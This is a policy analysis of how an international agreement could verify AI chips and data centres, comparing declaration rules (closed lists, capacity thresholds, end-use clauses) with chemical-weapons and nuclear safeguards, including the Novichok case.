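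The last point applies mainly to new chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that millions of chips were already in use and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. For these existing chips, they propose that states report their data centres and keep a register of the chips inside, and that inspectors check a random sample. The sites would also need security cameras if someone could remove chips between visits. They recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, and expect chips to be the more reliable target when the other party is a hostile state.

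Other proposals specify the records in more detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an international registry of chipmakers' production volumes, technical specifications and sales. A separate chain-of-custody system would record who has each high-performance chip and its declared use. Scher and colleagues would begin with several years of sales records from chip designers, server builders and distributors. National authorities would compare all of these records with the declared clusters, while international inspectors would see only samples. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

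That argument is convincing for a state that depends on imports, but weaker for one with its own chip factories, because the government can tell a factory to omit a production run from its records. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement of the rules, which is the hardest case for supply-chain tracking.

A register is especially useful against a state that divides its hardware. As Rahman notes, such a state needs more chips in total, and each extra chip raises the risk that the register will expose a gap. But engineers are getting better at training one model on different kinds of hardware. A state could therefore combine registered chips with older, unrecorded ones and exceed a limit without the verifier noticing.

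Estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, indicate how much of the world's AI hardware a verifier could trace today. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but the buildings it has identified house only 15%. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

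Information companies already collect would fill only part of the gap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to being usable. Cloud providers' billing records are usable now, and show which chips each customer used and for how long. But they cover one provider at a time and miss hardware that companies run for themselves. Ansari also argues that Executive Order 14110 proved that governments can administer compute reporting, which is generous given that BIS apparently never finalised its standing rule. Ansari adds that nobody has tested how complete the reports would be if companies wanted to hide something. The methods a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips, are the least developed in Ansari's ratings.

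### The smallest cluster that a verifier could find

A gap in the balance shows that chips may be missing but not where they are, so verifiers eventually have to search for buildings that might hold them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafters used their own judgement to estimate how hard this would be, and their commentary reports no search or experiment that tested the estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten have separately worked out what clusters of 10,000 chips and fewer would look like from outside. The table combines the two.

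| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider might notice | The drafters' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site, often publicly reported | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on an unexpectedly small building | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Unclear |
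| Below 100 | Less than 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | Possibly quite difficult |

An undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents is easier for verifiers to spot than one of 1,000, mainly because of its cooling equipment. The larger cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual in a satellite image. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use standard cooling equipment that would not stand out.

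The evidence for 10,000 as a dividing line is thin and comes largely from one publicly available program that classifies satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten recognise that this shows only that the larger sites can be detected. A more thorough effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to do so.

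The sample also did not test what happens when a state tries to hide a site, for example by putting the cluster inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier could not rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Electricity records have similar limits. A cluster draws a steady load day and night, unlike an office, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often verifiers monitoring power use would mistake other work for AI training. Utilities in the state would also have to provide the records, and a government hiding a cluster might not let them.

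People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, which a verifier could start without new technology. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A site with 10,000 accelerators needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, while a container with 100 may need only a handful of people. This method therefore also becomes weaker as the cluster gets smaller.

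### What a broader duty adds

A closed list is the easiest rule to check with a balance, but a verifier who finds unlisted hardware may be unable to act on it. Suppose an agreement lists chips by name, and an engineer tells the verifier about a building with 9,000 custom accelerators, each with a TPP of 8,000. The building has the capacity of about 4,500 H100s, but the verifier has no breach to report because the accelerators are not on the list.

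The verifier could still ask what the accelerators are for, but the state might not have to answer. The IAEA can seek clarification about anything it learns from open sources or other governments, but it assured states in its 2014 document that they would not have to provide information beyond their existing legal obligations. If a compute agreement followed the same principle, the closed list would limit both the hardware that states had to declare and the answers that a verifier could demand.

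Under an aggregate-capacity clause, the declaration would be incomplete without the 9,000 accelerators, and the verifier would only have to establish that the chips are there and roughly how powerful they are. If the clause instead covered end use, the state could answer that the chips are used to recommend videos, but the verifier would still have grounds to ask for evidence.

Whether undeclared hardware breaches the agreement also affects how a verifier can respond. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier facing ambiguous evidence could first request clarification and then, if necessary, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. Other governments are more likely to support these steps if the state may have broken the agreement than if it has merely declined to discuss hardware it was free to keep secret. A catch-all clause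 would also make violations easier for engineers to recognise. They would know that their employer had thousands of powerful chips in an unregistered building, but they might not know whether that chip model was on a list in an annex.

States could reasonably worry that a verifier, or a rival behind it, would misuse such a broad right to ask questions. Questions about a suspected cluster could be used to map military data centres, and a film studio or a university might have to prove repeatedly that its machines were harmless. The verifier would also have to be selective because there are so many possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres in the world that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. An inspectorate checking ten every working day would need four to twelve years to check them all, so it would still depend on shipping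 records, satellite images and informants to decide where to start.

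## Rules that combine a list with a catch-all

Chemical weapons inspectors also have far more sites than they can visit, because thousands of ordinary factories have equipment that could make poisons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in open terms, uses closed lists to define which chemicals companies must report, and adds a tonnage rule for plants that make unlisted ones. Drafters of a compute agreement could copy much of this structure.

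### An open ban with closed lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. The American version of the definition, *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, counts any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. For example, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell.

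The quantity condition gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory that tests gas masks can explain a few grams of nerve agent but not a tonne. An end-use clause for AI hardware could include a similar condition, so that a company with 10,000 accelerators would have to explain why it needs so many to recommend videos to 50,000 customers.

The Convention also has three closed lists, called schedules. A draft of the treaty from the Conference on Disarmament described them as listing chemicals that negotiators had identified for verification measures. Companies do not have to report an unlisted chemical as a scheduled chemical, but nobody may use it as a weapon. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper from the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), explains that a state must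 also declare any chemical weapons it holds, whatever they contain. One category of declared weapons covers those based on Schedule 1 chemicals, and another covers those based on all other chemicals.

The schedules differ in how dangerous the chemicals are and how much industry needs them. The site counts below come from OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on its work in 2024.

| Category | Chemicals | Sites declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
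|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Developed or used mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Usable for making weapons, with some legitimate uses but no large-scale production | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Usable for making weapons, but companies produce them in large quantities | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Unscheduled | Other organic chemicals above a set tonnage | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

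The amount that makes a plant subject to inspection generally rises as the chemicals become less dangerous. It is 10 kilograms a year for the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals, 10 tonnes for the least controlled ones and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3, according to *Thresholds*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

### Plants that make unlisted chemicals

The last row of the table is the closest parallel to an aggregate-capacity clause. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals" (roughly, identifiable carbon compounds) in the previous year. The state must also declare any site where a plant made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because many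 nerve and blister agents contain these elements.

Suppose a site makes 150 tonnes of dye and 40 tonnes of a flame retardant that contains phosphorus. Its total of 190 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold, but the state still has to declare the site because of the flame retardant. Inspectors cannot visit it under the routine rules, which allow visits only if the site's total exceeds 200 tonnes or one of its plants makes more than 200 tonnes of a chemical containing one of the three elements.

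The state gives the site's name, operator, address, main activities and approximate number of plants, but does not have to name the chemicals. It reports production only in wide ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor would learn little from the declaration. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. A ministry that cannot compile its list may ask the OPCW for help, and the two then consult to settle any questions about whether the list is complete.

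These sites made up 84% of the industrial sites that states had declared by the end of 2024. The OPCW inspected about 3% of those open to inspection that year. At that rate, it would need 32 years to visit each of them once. It selects sites at random, but some are more likely to be chosen, depending on their location, what the OPCW knows about the plant and proposals from states.

The Convention also limits how many of these inspections a state can receive. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites together, the annual maximum is three plus 5% of the state's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 100 sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2% of its sites. A similar limit in a compute agreement would favour the states with the most data centres, which are probably the ones other governments would most want to check.

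Chemical inspectors must also give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting an unscheduled site. That matters little for a chemical reactor, but a crew could empty several racks of servers in five days. The Additional Protocol is a better model because it normally requires only 24 hours' notice, and as little as two hours for a place on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting.

States make mistakes in their declarations even when the rules use numerical thresholds. In 2024 inspectors visited three unscheduled sites that were not open to inspection, because the states had made errors in their declarations. After 108 of that year's 200 industrial inspections, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. The OPCW also found discrepancies in 70% of the larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between states. A chip balance that relies on states'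 reports may have similar problems.

### The Novichok case

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A second incident with the same chemical that June killed one person. Britain concluded that the chemical was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The schedules, which had not changed since 1997, listed none of these agents.

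The attack was still unlawful, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated and had for years failed to declare its development programmes. Russia called the accusations unfounded. An OPCW team took samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The chemical's absence from the schedules therefore did not prevent the accusation or the investigation, nor did it excuse a state from declaring a stock of Novichok weapons.

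Novichoks were not subject to routine checks until June 2020, because Schedule 1 did not list them. A defence laboratory that made one to test protective clothing had no duty to declare the work under the Schedule 1 rules, and governments did not have to notify the OPCW if they sent the agent to one another. The tonnage rule covered chemicals containing phosphorus or fluorine, as Novichoks do, but only above 30 tonnes, and an assassin needs far less. Inspectors visited plants that made unscheduled chemicals mainly to check that they were not making Schedule 1 chemicals, which did not yet include Novichoks.

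Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the agents to Schedule 1. Russia objected at first but changed its position after other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The Convention's members approved both proposals on 27 November 2019. According to Chemistry World, they added five families of chemicals, the first additions since the treaty came into force. The new entries describe families of related molecules, so they don't need to name every variant, much as a parameter entry covers chips that do not yet exist.

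The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. The Convention had no specific rules on declaring newly listed chemicals, so the organisation's staff had to work them out from existing provisions. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave states until 2 October to declare facilities that were already working with the new chemicals and planned to continue in 2021. States had to give notice of transfers from 7 June, and their annual reports on past activities had to cover the new chemicals only from that date.

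Listing the agents made violations easier to prove. Because they are now Schedule 1 chemicals, a facility that produces more than small laboratory quantities of them without declaring it is in breach, whatever they are for. Before June 2020, the other states would have had to argue about their purpose. But a government that keeps a poison for assassinations is unlikely to declare it, and listing did not stop the agents' use. In August 2020, two months after the change, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok.

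Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, concluded that lists are inherently limited as a way to carry out a general prohibition, and recommended that states reaffirm and clarify the criterion. The case supports this, but it also suggests that the criterion needs lists. The criterion allowed states to condemn the attack, but it gave inspectors no routine way to look for the agent beforehand.

### Three layers for AI hardware

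A compute agreement could also begin with an open prohibition. Scher and colleagues' draft does this, defining a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whatever hardware it uses. The declaration rules could then have three layers, with more detailed reporting for the hardware that matters most. The thresholds below are invented for illustration.

The closed list would cover any processor with a TPP of at least 4,800, the figure in the main US export test. States would report each listed chip's type, serial number, location and operator. Because every listed chip counts, an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading chips over several buildings. Owners with only a few listed chips could use a short annual form.

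The aggregate-capacity clause would cover unlisted processors with a TPP of at least 1,600. A state would declare a set of these processors if their total capacity, including any listed chips on the same network, was more than 100 H100-equivalents, or 1,584,000 TPP. The state's report would be similar to the one for an unscheduled chemical plant, with the operator, address, main activity, main type of chip, and a capacity range such as 100 to 1,000 H100-equivalents.

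The remaining layer would cover end use. The verifier could ask what a declared cluster was for and what it had done over the past year, and the state would have to answer. The duty to declare the cluster would not depend on the answer. If a company switched its accelerators from video recommendations to model training, the state would not need to submit a new declaration that week, but it would have to mention the training if the verifier asked.

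The capacity clause brings back some of the vagueness that the list avoids. Officials would still have to decide whether two buildings with a cable between them contain one set or two. They would no longer have to decide whether a chip was designed primarily for AI, because the minimum of 1,600 TPP replaces that test. Wide ranges also make small errors less important, since a state that counts 700 H100-equivalents instead of 750 reports the same range. A state close to the threshold could ask for an advance ruling or rely on a safe harbour.

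Owners could still divide unlisted chips into sets below 100 H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids this, but a ban depends on proof of the owner's motive. The nuclear rules avoid the need for such proof by adding smaller holdings together. The EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), the version for 13 member states without nuclear weapons, requires certain raw uranium to be reported separately for each location that has more than 10 tonnes. Locations with between 1 and 10 tonnes must be reported as a combined figure if together they hold more than 10 tonnes.

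A compute agreement could treat unlisted sets of 10 to 100 H100-equivalents in the same way. The state would report one national total for them if that total exceeded 100. The Protocol does not require detailed accounting for its combined figure, so an estimate might be enough for chips too. The ministry would still have to survey many small owners, and a verifier could not easily tell a careless estimate from a dishonest one.

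Most of the extra reports would concern harmless hardware. The same is true of chemicals, and governments have accepted it for more than 20 years. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year for information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A film studio would probably tolerate a one-page form more readily than a register of serial numbers. It might object to inspections, so the verifier could visit only a small random sample of these sites each year.

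### The duty to answer questions

Under Article 2.c of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask a state for "amplifications or clarifications of any information provided under this Article", and the state must provide them if they are relevant to safeguards. If a state declares a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, for example, the IAEA can ask for more detail about the scale of the workshop's operations.

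The right covers only information that the state has already provided, so the IAEA cannot use Article 2.c to ask about a building that appears in no declaration. Article 2.b.(ii) partly fills this gap by letting the IAEA identify a location outside a nuclear site that it thinks could be functionally related to the site's activities. The state must then make "every reasonable effort" to describe what happens there and who is responsible. The IAEA may also ask to take environmental samples at other locations, but AI accelerators leave nothing comparable to traces of uranium.

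The question about end use would go further than Article 2.c if it also applied to undeclared buildings. For example, an informant might tell the verifier about a warehouse with an unusually large electricity supply. The state would then have to say whether the warehouse contained processors above the minimum and, if so, their approximate total capacity. If that total was above the threshold, the state would be in breach.

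States may refuse to discuss what their hardware is for, especially at military sites, though they already accept some questions of this kind about nuclear activities. The Additional Protocol requires them to describe the use of every building on a nuclear site, and the use or intended use of some uranium stocks. An answer about accelerators would often reveal more, since a company's next model is a valuable secret. The agreement could therefore let the state answer in broad categories, for example by giving the share of computing time that went to training, to serving customers and to scientific work.

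The agreement would also need to set a consequence for refusing to answer. Under the Protocol, the IAEA may not draw a conclusion about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to resolve it. In a compute agreement, the state could have 30 days to answer. If it refused, the verifier would treat the cluster as a training cluster and require a full register of its chips and an inspection. The state could ask for managed access, which both the nuclear and chemical rules use to let inspectors work while the state protects sensitive information. Nobody would have to prove what the chips were doing, but a state with something to hide might still give a false answer rather than refuse.

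Syria's chemical declaration shows that questions can uncover a good deal that an uncooperative government has hidden. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, the OPCW raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. Syria amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six chemical warfare agents. But the OPCW could never establish that the declaration was complete, and it later concluded that the Syrian authorities had continually tried to mislead it.

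The verifier's own staff should be able to ask these questions routinely. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any state demand a short-notice inspection of another, but according to the OPCW, none had done so by late 2025. Kelle notes that Britain did not use the Convention's formal clarification procedure after Salisbury, even though Russia had suggested part of it. Governments may have good diplomatic reasons for this restraint, but if every question about a data centre required one government to accuse another, the verifier might get few answers.

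### One inventory under four rules

Suppose a state has the following hardware. Apart from the H100's capacity, the figures are invented.

| Owner | Hardware | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 8,000 H100s at one site | 15,840 | 8,000 | Training language models |
| Cloud company | 3,000 accelerators of its own design at one site | 4,000 | 758 | Recommending videos, after six weeks of model training in the spring |
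| Animation studio | 2,000 consumer graphics cards in one building | 3,000 | 379 | Producing films |
| University | 12 H100s | 15,840 | 12 | Adjusting an existing large language model |

The cloud company's accelerator falls outside the list because it is weaker than the one in the earlier examples, which had a TPP of 8,000.

The list on its own covers every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. The end-use clause covers hardware that its owner is using to train large AI models on 31 December. The capacity clause on its own covers any set of "AI chips", as Scher and colleagues propose to define them, above 100 H100-equivalents. The combined rule follows the three layers described above.

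| Owner | List alone | End-use clause alone | Capacity clause alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Declared | Declared | Declared | Declared chip by chip |
| Cloud company | Missed | Missed | Declared | Declared as a range |
| Animation studio | Missed | Not covered | Disputed | Declared as a range |
| University | Declared | Disputed | Not covered | Declared on a short form |
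| Capacity certain to appear, in H100-equivalents | 8,012 | 8,000 | About 8,760 | About 9,150 |

Under the list alone, the state declares 88% of its capacity. It must report the university's 12 chips but not the cloud company's and the studio's hardware, which has about 95 times the chips' capacity.

The result under the end-use clause depends heavily on the date. The cloud company's accelerators are not counted because its training ended in the spring. If the AI developer finished a training run on 30 December and spent the next day serving customers, its 8,000 H100s could also be excluded. Whether the university's chips count is disputed, because adjusting an existing model may not be training.

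The capacity clause clearly covers the developer and the cloud company. The studio's graphics cards may or may not count as AI chips, but the combined rule settles that dispute with its minimum of 1,600 TPP, so the studio has to report machines that have never trained a model. If the verifier asks what the cards are for, the state can point to the studio's films, and the verifier might then agree not to ask again for a few years.

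If the drafters used only the capacity clause, with the same minimum, it would cover everything except the university. Adding the list would raise the total by only 12 H100-equivalents in this inventory, but by 7,200 in a country with 600 such universities. The list also supplies the serial numbers that a verifier needs to trace missing chips, and the ranges in the capacity clause are much too wide for that.

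The combination has gaps of its own. The cloud company could divide its accelerators among eight unconnected sites, with 375 chips in each:

$$375 \times 4{,}000 \div 15{,}840 \approx 95 \text{ H100-equivalents}.$$

None of the sites would need a separate declaration, though all eight would count toward the national total. An owner with 20,000 processors of 1,500 TPP each would have about 1,900 H100-equivalents but would not have to declare any of them, because every processor is below the minimum.

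### Borderline cases and changes to the list

Some borderline cases are questions of fact, such as a chip's TPP or whether two buildings share a network. The verifier's technical staff could decide these after a test or inspection, with a right of appeal to a panel of experts from several countries. During the appeal, the state could report the hardware as a range, so it would not gain by delaying or have to disclose serial numbers that the rules might not require.

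Thresholds and definitions are political choices. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, but the United States and China can each veto them. An emergency power allows the size of a covered cluster to be changed for 30 days, but not the definition of an AI chip. If a new American or Chinese chip fell outside the definition, the government whose companies used it could therefore veto adding it.

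A layered agreement could make additions to the list easier. Declarations under the capacity clause would name the main type of chip, so the verifier's staff could see which unlisted chips were becoming common. The staff would have to propose a type for the list once declared sets of it passed 5,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, which is about 19,800 chips for the cloud company's accelerator. The addition would take effect after four months, the same delay as under the Additional Protocol, unless two-thirds of the parties objected. No single state could block an addition, but some governments might not join an agreement that could expand without their consent.

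A delay in updating the list would also do less harm than under a list alone. If a manufacturer redesigned a chip to have a TPP of 4,700, just below the list's threshold of 4,800, large sets of these chips would still appear in declarations as ranges until the parties acted. Once the parties added the chip to the list, each state would have to add serial numbers and any smaller holdings to its declaration by a date fixed in the agreement, so the verifier's staff would not have to improvise a deadline, as the OPCW's staff did in 2020. If the parties raised the threshold because 4,800 TPP had become ordinary, older chips would leave the list. Large sets of them would remain in the declarations, but their owners would no longer have to account for each chip.
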